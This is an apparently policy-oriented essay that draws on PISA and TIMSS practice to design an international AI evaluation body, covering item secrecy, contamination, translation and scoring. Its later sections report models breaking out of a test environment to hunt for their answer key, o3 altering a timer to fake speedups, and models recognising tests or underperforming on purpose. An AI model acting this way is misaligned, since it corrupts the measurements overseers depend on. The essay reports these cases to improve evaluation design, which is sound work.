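| Fewer attempts or less time than the rules require | Scores, with a warning that they are probably too low |
| Only results from tests the company ran itself | The company's figures in an annex, off the common scale |
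| Nothing, because the company refused | The model's name and "access refused" |
| Nothing, because a government prevented it | The model's name and "access blocked", with the government's name |
| A version that differs from the one on sale | The finding itself, in place of the score |

The blanks follow PISA's treatment of incomplete questionnaires, and the annex follows the way Spain's national report handled Catalonia. Wherever possible, a warning should also indicate whether the score is probably too high or too low, as Murcia's did, because that is much more useful to readers than "interpret with caution".

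These rules leave less to judgement than PISA's do. PISA adjudicators could keep Denmark in the tables without a warning because they had data on hundreds of schools. Evaluators with limited access to a single model that nobody else can examine have no comparable way to show that the limits did not distort their results. Developers will also compare their treatment with their competitors', and a fixed rule is easier to defend to all of them.

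Someone still has to decide which row of the table applies. Leaving that to a board of governments, as PISA does with anomalous data, would give the US and Chinese governments a vote on warnings about their own companies. The board should approve the rules and leave individual cases to specialists who don't work for a developer. A referee should settle disputes about access.

The checks should also come earlier than PISA's. If someone had reviewed the Catalan exemptions in spring 2025, the schools could still have tested more of those students. Evaluators should confirm the model's version, settings and safeguards before a test starts, and companies should commit to publication by then too. PISA lets a country withdraw its data only before it has seen other countries' data. A developer that could see its rivals' scores first would be tempted to withdraw its poor results.

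A monitoring body should be able to revise any of its decisions, because proof that a company supplied the wrong model might surface months later. The OECD similarly says it may adjust its treatment of the 2025 data as new evidence emerges.

A company that expected a bad score might still prefer to be listed as "access refused". Member governments could discourage this by declining to buy any model to which the body had been refused access.

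## How test questions are written, kept secret and replaced

Once a developer has agreed to a test, the monitoring body has to give the model the questions. Showing questions to students is fairly safe, because a 15-year-old sees part of the test for two hours and never takes it again. An AI model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives a copy of everything sent to the model. PISA and TIMSS have good methods for writing, guarding and retiring questions, but those methods depend on using the same secret questions for years, which is much harder with AI.

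### From first draft to final test

According to *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments* (Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel, 2024), staff at Boston College began work on the 2023 items by updating the framework, and each country's research coordinator marked every topic as one to keep, delete or modify. The staff then counted the old items they could reuse on each topic to see how many new ones they needed.

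In February 2021 about 120 people from 50 countries met online and drafted roughly 1,000 questions. They worked from a manual, which includes the rule that no question may give a clue to another's answer. Prices are in an invented currency, the zed, so that translators don't have to convert them. Staff chose the most promising drafts and revised them. A committee of 15 specialists from the participating countries reviewed the revised questions, and then the national coordinators did.

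Nearly 113,000 students tried out 596 items in the field trial, which began in March 2022 and was meant to collect about 200 answers per item in each country. Staff dropped items that were too easy or too hard, as well as those that strong students got right hardly more often than weak ones (low discrimination). Each country checked its own results for oddities that might come from a bad translation. The final test had 336 new items and 450 old ones.

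PISA develops its items in a similar way, except that contractors write them. The specialists who wrote the framework check that the items fit it, and every participating country rates the items before the field trial and reviews the final selection afterwards, according to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*. After the field trial for 2025, Germany's team reviewed all the test tasks again (PISA National Center's *Detailed information*).

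The first students took the TIMSS test two years after its question-writing workshop. A body that tests AI can't wait that long. It could move faster because a model can answer 600 questions overnight, so most of the remaining time would go to human review.

Trying out test questions on a developer's servers would reveal them before the real test. The body could instead run the trials on its own computers, using models that anyone can download. This would expose ambiguous wording and faulty marking without leaking the questions. It would not show how hard a question is for the best models, but a question that a weaker downloadable model solved every time would be useless for comparing stronger ones.

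### Why old questions stay secret

TIMSS follows a maxim that Aldrich and colleagues credit to the statisticians Albert Beaton and John Tukey: "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure." Trend items, which are repeated unchanged from earlier rounds, let statisticians put results from different rounds on one scale. In TIMSS 2023, each subject and grade had 14 blocks of items, eight of them from the 2019 test (Yin and Foy, *TIMSS 2023 Assessment Design*). Some of those eight had first appeared in 2015. According to the IEA, an item is typically used in three rounds over eight years before it is retired.

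The share of old items in PISA depends on the subject. In 2022, when mathematics was the main subject, 74 of the 234 mathematics items came from earlier rounds, as did all the reading and science items.

A leak would make such items misleading. Suppose half of a country's students answered a trend item correctly in 2019, and by 2023 one student in ten had learned the answer in advance. Even if students' ability had not changed, 55% would now get the item right. Statisticians who assumed the item was as hard as before would conclude that students had improved. A single leaked item would stand out from the others, but if all the trend items leaked at once, the false improvement would look much like a real one.

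The OECD therefore treats all test materials, including drafts, as confidential. Only students during the test session and approved project staff working under formal confidentiality arrangements may see them. National centres may not show any live item to schools beforehand. They may hand out questions that the OECD has released, but not arrange them into a practice test. Schools are also not supposed to drill students on the skills in PISA's items in order to raise scores. The OECD says results could otherwise show only how well students had memorised the items.

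The rules also require the software that holds the student lists and data to run on encrypted machines that cannot be reached from the internet, and never on a cloud server. A national centre that allows remote access anyway takes responsibility for the added risk.

These precautions can't keep the questions completely secret, because hundreds of specialists see them and hundreds of thousands of students see some of them. But each student in TIMSS 2023 got only four of the 28 blocks for their grade, and most people remember little of a test they took years ago. Students also have no reason to pool what they remember, so the exposure does limited harm. An AI developer would have a reason to pool the questions and wouldn't forget them.

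### What the public gets to see

TIMSS used to publish a large share of its test. *TIMSS 2015 Assessment Design*, by Martin, Mullis and Foy, set out a plan to release six of the 14 blocks of questions in each subject (about 43%) with the 2015 results and keep the other eight for later rounds. Three of the six were from 2007, two were from 2011 and one was new, so most of the released questions had already been used in more than one round. TIMSS also released six blocks per subject and kept eight after the 2011 round.

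According to its *Restricted Use Items*, the IEA has since stopped releasing items to the public without permission. It prints a selection in its international reports and provides other retired items on request, under its *Permission Request Guidelines*. The OECD also prints examples of PISA questions in an annex to its results, as it did for 2025.

Svein Sjøberg, a science educator at the University of Oslo and a long-standing critic of PISA, objects that outsiders can't check a test whose questions they may not read. Teachers can't examine a secret question to judge whether it tests a useful skill, and researchers can't publish critiques of it.

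Anyone can read the frameworks and sample items, but a framework can't prove that the test items measure what they are supposed to, and the OECD and the IEA choose the samples. Experts from every participating country inspect the full test and have a good reason to look for questions that would put their own students at a disadvantage, but they also work for the programme and can't discuss live items in public.

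The programmes publish students' answers to each item, so researchers can learn a good deal without seeing the questions. An analyst can find, for instance, that one item was unusually hard for girls in a certain country, but can't tell whether a clumsy translation was to blame without reading the item. The IEA also shares logs from TIMSS 2019 that record each answer a student gave or changed, but it altered them, in part to keep the items confidential (IEA's *TIMSS 2019 Restricted Use Data*).

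A better answer to Sjøberg would be to let a few independent academics read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict without quoting the questions. They should not work for the programme or for any ministry taking part. A body that tests AI would need such reviewers even more, because errors are common in AI benchmarks. In early 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made of real software bugs, and found that many of the problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Anyone could check that finding because the benchmark was public, but similar errors in a secret test could go unnoticed for years.

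### How AI models come to know the questions

OpenAI's audit also shows the danger of publishing test questions. For some problems, leading models, including OpenAI's own, could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the question's wording. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

Such direct evidence is rare, so researchers usually look for a gap in scores between old and new questions, or between public and private ones. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, released a harder programming benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro. Some of its problems come from public software projects and others from the private code of start-ups. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public problems but about 15% of the private ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public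 problems and about 18% of the private ones.

Contamination may not explain all of this gap, since the start-ups' code may be harder to work with. In 2025, the MathArena project instead tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers published the problems, before any developer could have trained on them. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on a well-known American competition from the year before.

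Contamination also varies between developers. In 2024, Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics questions to match the style and difficulty of a popular public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both. A monitoring body therefore can't correct for contamination by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

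A test question can end up in training data without being on the internet, because a developer can log what evaluators send. Developers commonly promise not to train on business customers' data, but an outsider can't easily check that they keep this promise. Even a developer that kept it could learn from the logs which kinds of task the test contained, then pay contractors to write similar ones for training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that training on a benchmark's format alone can raise a model's score.

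Leaks could also come from the evaluators, and they become more likely as more institutes have the tasks. TIMSS could invite writers from 50 countries because a leaked question about fractions harms only the test, but a leaked test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help someone make one. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the two institutes share their evaluation standards and software with the international network by default, but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, including the tasks themselves.

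This suggests a different division of labour from PISA's, where every participant sees the questions. Every member could help write the framework and propose ordinary items, for example in programming or mathematics. A much smaller group with security clearance would write the items on dangerous abilities, and most members would see only the results.

### How fast a secret pool runs out

Suppose a monitoring body has a pool of 1,000 items and draws 100 at random for each test, always from the full pool. Each item has a 90% chance of being left out of any given test, so the expected share of items still unused after *n* tests is 0.9ⁿ.

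After four tests of its models, a developer has not seen 66% of the pool (0.9⁴). After three developers have taken four tests each, twelve in total, only 28% of the items (0.9¹²) remain unused. The 66% figure applies if developers keep the questions to themselves. A cautious body would plan for 28%, because questions could spread, perhaps through staff who change jobs or contractors who write training data for several companies.

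For example, a model might be able to solve half of the items unaided. At the fifth test, its developer will have seen about 34 of the 100 items before. If the developer trained the model on all of them and the model now answers them perfectly, it will get those 34 right and half of the other 66, for a score of 67%. An observer who saw only the total would think the model had improved by 17 points.

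The body could detect this, as Epoch AI can with FrontierMath, if it kept a record of which developer had seen which items. The model would score 100% on the items its developer had seen and 50% on the rest, a gap far too wide to be luck. Smaller amounts of contamination are harder to detect. With 34 items in one group and 66 in the other, a gap of up to about 20 points could be chance. With ten times as many items in each group, chance could explain a gap of only about six or seven points.

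The body could also make the pool last longer by giving all developers the same 100 items at the same time. Four rounds would then expose 34% of the pool however many developers took part, compared with 72% if three developers had separate draws. Comparisons between models would also be fairer, since no developer could draw an easier set. If the body never returned used items to the pool, no developer would see an item twice, but the pool would run out after ten rounds, or two and a half years at one round per quarter.

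### Comparing the remedies

No single measure solves the problem, because each protects against a different danger.

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private test set | Keeps the questions off the internet | The developer of a tested model can still see them |
| Fresh items | Ensures that no model has trained on the exact questions | Expensive, and nobody yet knows how hard the items are |
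| Generated variants | Makes a memorised answer useless | A model can learn the pattern behind the variants |
| Neutral computers | Stops the developer from keeping a copy | The developer must let its model run outside its full control |
| Release after retirement | Lets outsiders check the test | Makes the released items useless for later tests |

A private set of questions is the cheapest protection, but it works best the first time a developer's model takes the test and loses value with every later use. Familiarity with the format is a problem even when the questions stay private. In late 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles that were not public. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, yet its reasoning used the colours that usually stand for those numbers, which the foundation had not mentioned.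 Its training data had evidently included many puzzles of this type.

New questions are the most reliable remedy, but they are expensive. The budget sketched earlier for a monitoring body allowed for a test of 1,000 questions every quarter and 300 new questions a year, at $7,500 each. At that rate, a question would stay in use for more than three years, and a developer whose models took every test would see it about 13 times. Using each question only once would require 4,000 new questions a year, which would cost $30 million, more than the entire budget.

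A more realistic plan would use the 300 new questions for the comparison that matters most. Each quarter, the body could report a headline score based only on 75 unseen questions. This score would be less precise. For a model that got about half of the questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions would be about 11 points either way, falling to about six points over a full year, with 300 questions. Cheaper questions would help, and member institutes could supply some of them, as the TIMSS countries do. Long tasks for AI agents would remain expensive. They resemble the interactive scenarios in TIMSS, which took so long to develop that staff began drafting them in January 2020, more than a year before the writing workshop.

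Fresh items would also reduce the need for trend items. PISA has to give old questions to new students because the students it tested in 2015 are no longer 15. Old AI models can still be tested, so the body could give each year's new questions to both last year's models and this year's, and measure progress without reusing any questions. Developers do withdraw old models, so the body would need either their agreement to keep some versions available or a set of downloadable models that it could run itself. Running the models itself would also keep the questions hidden from developers.

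A program can add to the supply of questions by taking one mathematics problem and producing hundreds of variants with different names and numbers. Researchers at Apple did this with school mathematics questions in 2024 and found that models' scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. Variants can therefore help detect memorised answers. But a variant with larger numbers may be harder, so the body would have to try out the variants before treating them as equivalent. The method also suits arithmetic much better than tasks such as repairing a large program, where changing the surface details leaves the solution largely the same.

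Running the tests on neutral computers would go furthest towards restoring the conditions of a school test, because the developer would not see the questions. Developers have a strong reason to refuse, since anyone who copied the model's weights, the numbers that define it, would have the model. Some modern processors offer a possible compromise, because they can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it and prove to an outsider which program is running. A developer could load its model and the evaluators could load their questions, and neither would be able to read the other's material. Both sides would have to trust the maker of the processor, and the system would be difficult to set up for agents that need many tools and websites.

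The computers must also keep the answers away from the model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that in July 2026, models broke out of their test environment and searched for the answer key to their own evaluation. The safest place for an answer key is on a separate machine that marks the work after the test ends.

Releasing retired questions does not prevent contamination, but it is the best available answer to Sjøberg's objection. The body could publish each batch about a year after its last use, with the models' answers and marks. Critics could then look for wrong answers, unfair marking and questions that had little to do with the stated construct. Questions on dangerous abilities would have to stay secret, so the public would depend on the independent reviewers to check them.

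The body could publish a cryptographic hash of the full set of questions on the day of the test. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. When the body later released the questions, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that they were the ones the models had answered and that the body had not replaced any embarrassing ones.

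## How testing conditions are kept the same across languages and systems

Two test-takers can answer the same secret questions under different conditions. One may have read a clumsy translation, or had no reason to try. PISA has detailed rules to prevent this, but they have failed several times. An AI monitoring body would run into similar failures. It would also face a problem that schools don't have, because an AI system's score can change several-fold depending on the tools and instructions a tester gives it.

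### Translating the questions

PISA's contractors write the questions in English and produce a French version alongside. The programme has required both versions since it began, according to the OECD's *Translation and Verification of Survey Materials*. Translating a question into French exposes ambiguous English before dozens of national teams have to work from it. Those teams can also compare the two versions, and a detail that appears in only one is probably a quirk of that language.

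After a national team reconciles its two independent translations, international verifiers check the result against the English or French source text. The verifiers are native speakers of the language used in the country's schools and know its education system, according to the OECD. If a team deliberately departs from the source text, for instance by replacing an unfamiliar name, it records the change in a spreadsheet. A translation referee then reviews the verifiers' recommendations. The OECD's *The development and implementation of PISA* shows that in 2025 the referee came from a different company than the one in charge of verification.

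The verification company cApStAn was due to support more than 90 translation teams working on over 120 national or regional versions, according to MultiLingual's *cApStAn joins forces with ACER and OAT to implement PISA 2025*.

A translation can have the right meaning and still make a question easier or harder. The standards therefore also call for the same amount of information, a similar level of formality and the same word matches between passage and question. For example, if an English passage says that a town banned cars and the question asks why the town banned them, a weak reader can find the answer by looking for the word "banned". A translator who uses a synonym in the question because it reads better removes that clue.

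The contractors verify only languages that more than 10% of a country's target population uses for the test, so translations into smaller languages depend more on the national team. For the 2029 round, cApStAn will supply automated translations in every PISA language. This could save a lot of work, but if both translators start from the same machine draft, their versions will no longer be independent, and both may keep its mistakes.

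### How statistics expose a bad translation

In a well-known example, a test question in English and Swedish asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The right answer was the sea. The Swedish version used "swimming feet" for "webbed feet", which gave the answer away. The testing specialist Ronald Hambleton used this example for years to show how a translation that looks faithful can ruin a question.

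Statisticians can detect such errors without knowing any Swedish. They look for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. They match students from the two countries who did equally well on the rest of the test, then compare how often each group got the question right. Suppose that, among students who answered half of the other questions correctly, 50% of the English speakers and 75% of the Swedish speakers got the bird question right. Since the comparison already accounts for how much science the students know, something about the question must have helped the Swedish speakers.

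If the oddity appears in the field trial, the national team can correct the wording. If it appears in the main test, the statisticians can drop the question for that country or estimate its difficulty there separately.

The method has two limits. It shows that a question works differently in two countries but not why, and translation is only one possible reason. *Detection of cultural and linguistic differential item functioning in reading assessment* (2025), which compares other countries with the United States on PISA's 2018 reading test, examines students' goals and their view of the teaching as well as language. The more serious limit is that the method compares each question with the others. If every text became a little longer and harder in one language, no single question would stand out, and the students would wrongly appear weaker.

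AI testers can check translations better than testers of students can, because the same model can take the test in both languages. A model that is weak in Telugu, for example, will do worse on most of the Telugu questions, but models will fail a mistranslated question even if they can solve it in English and can handle the rest of the Telugu test. A monitoring body could screen its translations in advance by running several downloadable models on both versions and sending the suspicious questions to native speakers.

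### The same session in every school

PISA's standards are just as strict about the test session. The person in charge may not be a relative or acquaintance of any student in the room, and may not teach any of them reading, mathematics or science. Preferably, this person does not work at the school. They must read a script to the students word for word. Countries using computers have ten weeks to complete all their sessions and may not schedule them in the first six weeks of the school year.

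Independent monitors visit ten sessions in each country, which the contractors choose to represent a variety of schools. A normal sample has at least 150 schools, so monitors visit no more than about one in 15.

Small lapses can leave a country without a score. In 2006, a printing error in the American test booklets sent students to the wrong pages for some reading passages, and the OECD published no reading score for the United States that year. The standards still require countries that test on paper to submit printed copies of the field trial booklets for approval.

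Countries also follow common procedures for marking written answers. National representatives attend an international training session, then train the markers in their own countries. All markers use the same guide, which describes which answers earn credit. Several markers independently mark the same sample of answers, and PISA aims for them to agree at least 92% of the time across a subject and at least 85% of the time on every question. Bilingual markers in each country also mark a common set of English answers to check whether one country's markers are more generous than another's.

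### From paper to computer

In 2015 PISA moved from paper to computers in 58 countries and economies, while 15 stayed with paper. Before the main test, the OECD used the field trial to check whether the change made questions harder. Schools assigned students at random to answer the same questions on paper or on screen, so any systematic difference in scores, known as a mode effect, had to come from the change of format.

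John Jerrim, an education researcher then at University College London, and several colleagues analysed the field trial data from three countries and found that students who used computers scored lower than those who used paper in all three. The gap averaged 22 points across the three subjects in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden, according to *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, a summary by the Australian advocacy group Save Our Schools. In Germany, the gap in science was 26 points. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018) equated 20 points with about six months of schooling, but the OECD now equates 20 points with a full year.

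The OECD adjusted the main results to compensate. It used questions that were equally hard in both formats to connect the old scale to the new one, and estimated new difficulties for the others. Jerrim's team concluded that this reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores* reported an OECD official's reply that readers should be cautious, because the field trial "was not designed to support mode-effect analysis at the country level".

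The OECD was right about the trial's design, but if the trial was too small to measure the effect in each country, it was also too small to show that one adjustment suited every country. If the switch hurt German students twice as much as Swedish students, a common adjustment would leave Germany's score too low and Sweden's too high. Among the 30 strongest countries in science in 2012, 11 declined significantly in 2015 and only Portugal improved, but nobody can say exactly how much of this decline was real.

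AI tests go through changes of this kind much more often. A new version of the software that connects a model to its tools can suddenly raise every score. Scores can also depend on the company that hosts the model, because some hosts save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely or shortening the text it can handle at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record which provider they used, run a few questions first and investigate if the results differ substantially from published ones.

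A monitoring body should also run its old and new set-ups side by side for one round before switching. PISA had to assign students randomly to one set-up or the other because taking a test once affects how a student does the second time. An AI model can take the same test fresh under both set-ups, so the body could measure the effect of the switch on each model separately instead of assuming that the same adjustment suits them all.

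### Students who don't try

PISA does not count towards anyone's school marks, and its standards forbid rewards linked to scores. Some students therefore have little reason to make an effort, which distorts comparisons when effort differs between countries or years.

The OECD left Spain's reading score out of the 2018 PISA results it published in December 2019 because some students had not taken the test seriously. Some regions had moved important exams for 15- and 16-year-olds earlier in the year, so they overlapped with the end of PISA testing. A number of students resented the extra test and "did not try their best", as the OECD later put it. Some raced through a section that asked whether simple sentences made sense, giving answers in obvious patterns. The OECD released the score in July 2020, with a warning that comparisons with earlier rounds might not be sound. It was 477, down 19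 points from 2015. Only a minority of students showed clear signs of not trying, but no one can tell from the data how many others tried a little less than usual.

In a study published in 2019, the economist Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested how effort affects scores. They gave old PISA mathematics questions to students in two American high schools and four in Shanghai. Just before the test, some students received cash, $25 in the American schools, and learned that they would lose part of it for each wrong or missing answer. They had no time to study, so the money could only affect how hard they tried. American scores rose substantially and Shanghai's did not, probably because the Shanghai students were already trying hard. The researchers estimated that a similar gain across the whole country would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in PISA mathematics. Two schools can't represent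 a country, so the exact rank means little. But the experiment shows that scores on a low-stakes test depend partly on motivation, and more so in some places than in others.

Surveys of student effort suggest a similar pattern, though their results are easy to overstate. SSTUWA's *PISA test effort by local students low*, from an Australian teachers' union, reports that nearly four in five Australian students did not fully try in PISA 2022, with wide differences between countries. PISA asks students to rate their effort on a ten-point scale, so if "not fully" covers everyone who chose less than ten, many of those students may have tried quite hard.

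Tiredness lowers reading scores in every PISA round, but it does not seem to explain why they are falling. For the 2025 round, the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that students scored more than ten points lower in reading, on average, when it came in the second hour instead of the first. This gap was no wider than in earlier rounds, and the decline since 2018 was usually steeper among students who took reading first. The OECD also found that a slightly smaller share of students than before gave the same answer to every statement in a group that included opposites, such as "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school".

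### Equal conditions or best performance

An AI model doesn't get bored during a long test, but its score depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. Unlike PISA, the Network's July 2026 guidance treats marking separately from the prompts and settings that produce the answers. The same markers should always apply the same criteria to every model, but the prompts and settings may differ depending on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should look for the prompt that suits it, because a prompt that works badly on that model is a poor measure of its abilities.

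A 2024 study by Princeton University researchers shows how much testing conditions matter. They tested two leading models of the time on a large set of real software bugs. In one set-up, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its repair in one go. In the other, the researchers' toolkit, SWE-agent, let the model look through the project, edit files and run the code.

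| Model | Bugs fixed in one go | Bugs fixed with the toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.8% | 10.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo did almost ten times better with the toolkit, and the ranking of the two models reversed. Both models had the same conditions in each comparison, so evaluators who keep conditions identical still have to choose which conditions to use, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

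When testers seek each model's best performance, the result depends on their skill and patience, and developers usually know their own models better than any outsider. A tester who spends a month on one model and a day on another has not compared them fairly. A tester can also adjust the prompts until they suit the questions in the test, which inflates the score. The Network's guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. A monitoring body that published its old questions after a year could make the adjustments on those and keep all its new questions for the final score.

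The guidance leaves the choice to the evaluator, and in UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* the Network's members likewise agree that it should follow from the objective. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most a model can do in skilled hands. A hospital wants to know what will happen when its staff use the model in the ordinary way. A monitoring body would have readers of both kinds, so it should publish two scores with different rules:

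| Condition | Standard score | Best-effort score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The same for every model | Adjusted for each model |
| Tools | One common set | Any set-up the body can inspect and run, including the developer's own |
| Reasoning setting | Default | Highest on sale |
| What stays equal | The whole session | The staff time and computing spent on adjustments |
| Marking | The same guide and markers | The same guide and markers |

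When the aim is to measure a model's best performance, the closest equivalent to PISA's equal conditions is for testers to put equal effort into each model. This isn't perfect, because the same amount of time may improve one model's results more than another's, but anyone can check whether the body kept to it. Governments could also use the gap between a model's two scores to judge how much its abilities depend on expert handling.

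### The same task in another language

The Network has run several joint tests to learn how to compare AI across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in ten languages of whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded safely to requests involving crime, private information or attempts to get round their safeguards. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. The weakest results involved attempts to get round the safeguards, where at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

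The exercise tested safeguards, not ability, so it doesn't show how much less capable the models are in Kiswahili, but its lessons about method apply to tests of either. Canada's team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin. The team also had to judge answers about copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, although the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A request that breaks the law in one country may be harmless in another, so even a perfectly translated question may not be equivalent.

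A later exercise tested AI agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that participants had to translate the tasks and about 1,000 simulated tools, which are pieces of code. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed for it, and the tool failed. A reader who saw only the total scores might have mistaken this for a weakness of the model in that language.

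Both exercises also cast doubt on the Network's rule about identical marking. The testers used AI models as judges and had native speakers mark the same answers. In the first exercise, the AI judge disagreed with people in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the second, the disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 41% across judges and languages. PISA's markers are supposed to agree at least 85% of the time on every question, and few of these combinations of judge and language would meet that standard. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, often because they missed harmful details that followed a warning. But both judges in the second exercise were stricter than people on the Mandarin answers.

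A single AI judge is therefore not a constant standard, even with the same instructions every time. The judge may make results look better or worse in one language than in another. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a still earlier exercise in which automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human speakers found errors in them. A monitoring body should have people mark a sample of answers in every language it reports, publish how often they disagree with the judge, and leave out languages where the disagreement is too large.

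The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to the summary, the panel's brief points to substantial differences in performance in many underrepresented languages, and to safeguards that are easier to get round in some of them. The panel's brief supports test sets made with native speakers, which let countries see how AI works in their own languages and circumstances.

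The Norwegian research centre Simula tested 21 models for its *State of AI in Norway*, published in August 2026, using scenarios about local matters such as the welfare agency and the national electronic ID. In health scenarios, versions of Google's Gemma 3 models that the National Library of Norway had adapted to Norwegian scored up to 22.8 points higher than the originals on a 100-point scale. An English test would not have shown this improvement. But the two largest adapted models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who insisted on something false, perhaps because their training had made them more accommodating.

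PISA would not let a country write its own questions, because other countries couldn't compare their results with it. A monitoring body could still accept local tests as an extra section, like the national options that PISA countries may give after the main test. A Norwegian section, for example, would show how well each model serves Norwegians, while the common questions would still allow its performance to be compared across languages.

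### One try or several

A student answers a PISA question once, and statisticians count luck as part of the margin of error. An AI model's answers also vary between attempts, even on settings meant to remove chance, but testers can repeat a question as often as their budget allows. They then have to decide how to score the repeated attempts.

If a model solves a task 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.6⁵, or 8%. The 99% matters to someone who wants to break into a computer system and can keep trying, while the 8% matters to a pharmacist who will rely on every answer.

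A single attempt can make a model look more dependable than it is, as the Norwegian tests showed. In these tests, an AI model played a user who rephrased the request and insisted over several turns. Each test ran ten times per model. Models often answered correctly at first, then gave up the correct answer under pressure. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently claimed something false, 85–92% of responses were critical failures.

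The Network's two language exercises relied on a single run per language, though in the first the testers had repeated a few runs in English and Japanese and found the results sufficiently consistent. The exercise on agents had only 156 tasks per language. At a pass rate of 46%, the average for the stronger of the two agents, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Many of the differences between languages were no larger than that. A monitoring body should run each task several times and report both the average pass rate and the share of tasks the model passed every time. For dangerous abilities, it should also report the share passed at least once.

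### Models that recognise the test

Spain's students knew that PISA didn't count, and AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which may change what they do. In the Network's exercise on agents, one task asked the model to invent a false identity and use it to apply for an American Social Security number. The agent did so, but called the task a simulation and warned that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". Annotators counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to detect that its environment was not real. Some of the simulated tools made this easy because they didn't work like the websites they imitated.

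Needham and colleagues also measured this ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by showing models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use and asking which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

Models' ability to recognise tests matters most in tests of behaviour. If a model refuses a criminal request because it suspects it is being tested, it may still comply when a real criminal asks. In tests of ability, a model may deliberately underperform, for example because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. The Network's guidance tells evaluators to report any case in which a model says that it recognises a test, but warns that a model may recognise one without saying so. Realistic tasks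 make a test harder to recognise. A monitoring body that bought access through ordinary customer accounts could also mix test tasks into work that looks like any other customer's. That would protect against suspicious wording but not against a developer who had trained the model on the test's format.

Cheating is easier to detect because it leaves traces. In 2025 the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes raised its score without doing the work. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, it altered the timer. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the code that calculated its score, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at other software tasks. In June 2026 METR reported that cheating had spoiled its measurement of another model.

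Cheating can make a model's score hard to interpret. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 30 are cheats. The model scores 70% if the tester counts the cheats as successes, 40% if the tester counts them as failures, and 57% if the tester leaves them out. None of these scores reliably measures the model's ability, because nobody knows how many of those 30 tasks it could have solved honestly.

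The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. Testers can also cut off the internet for tasks that don't need it. PISA's monitors see only ten sessions per country, but an AI evaluator can keep a full record of every attempt and have software search all of them for signs of cheating, with people checking a sample. If cheating remains common after a second run, the body should publish the lowest and highest possible scores, in this case 40% and 70%, with a warning, instead of a single number in between.

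## How answers to different questions become one comparable scale

The OECD can't score PISA by counting right answers, because students answer different questions. Instead, it uses item response theory, which puts students' ability and the questions' difficulty on one scale. Several research groups now use almost the same mathematics to compare AI models that have taken different benchmarks. The method has worked fairly well for PISA, but it relies on thousands of independent test-takers and on questions that stay about equally hard for years, and a body monitoring AI would have neither.

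### Ten hours of science, one hour per student

The field trial for PISA 2025 had 20 half-hour blocks of science questions, according to Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel. Nobody could sit through ten hours of science, and a test short enough for one student would leave out most of the subject. PISA therefore uses matrix sampling, in which each student answers only part of the pool and a country's students cover all of it between them. In 2025 a student normally spent an hour on each of two subjects, in these proportions:

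| Subjects | Share of students |
| --- | --- |
| Science and mathematics | 31% |
| Science and reading | 31% |
| Science and computational problem solving | 20% |
| Reading and mathematics | 6% |
| Reading and computational problem solving | 6% |
| Mathematics and computational problem solving | 6% |

So 82% of students answered science questions, but only 43% answered any in reading, and the same share answered any in mathematics.

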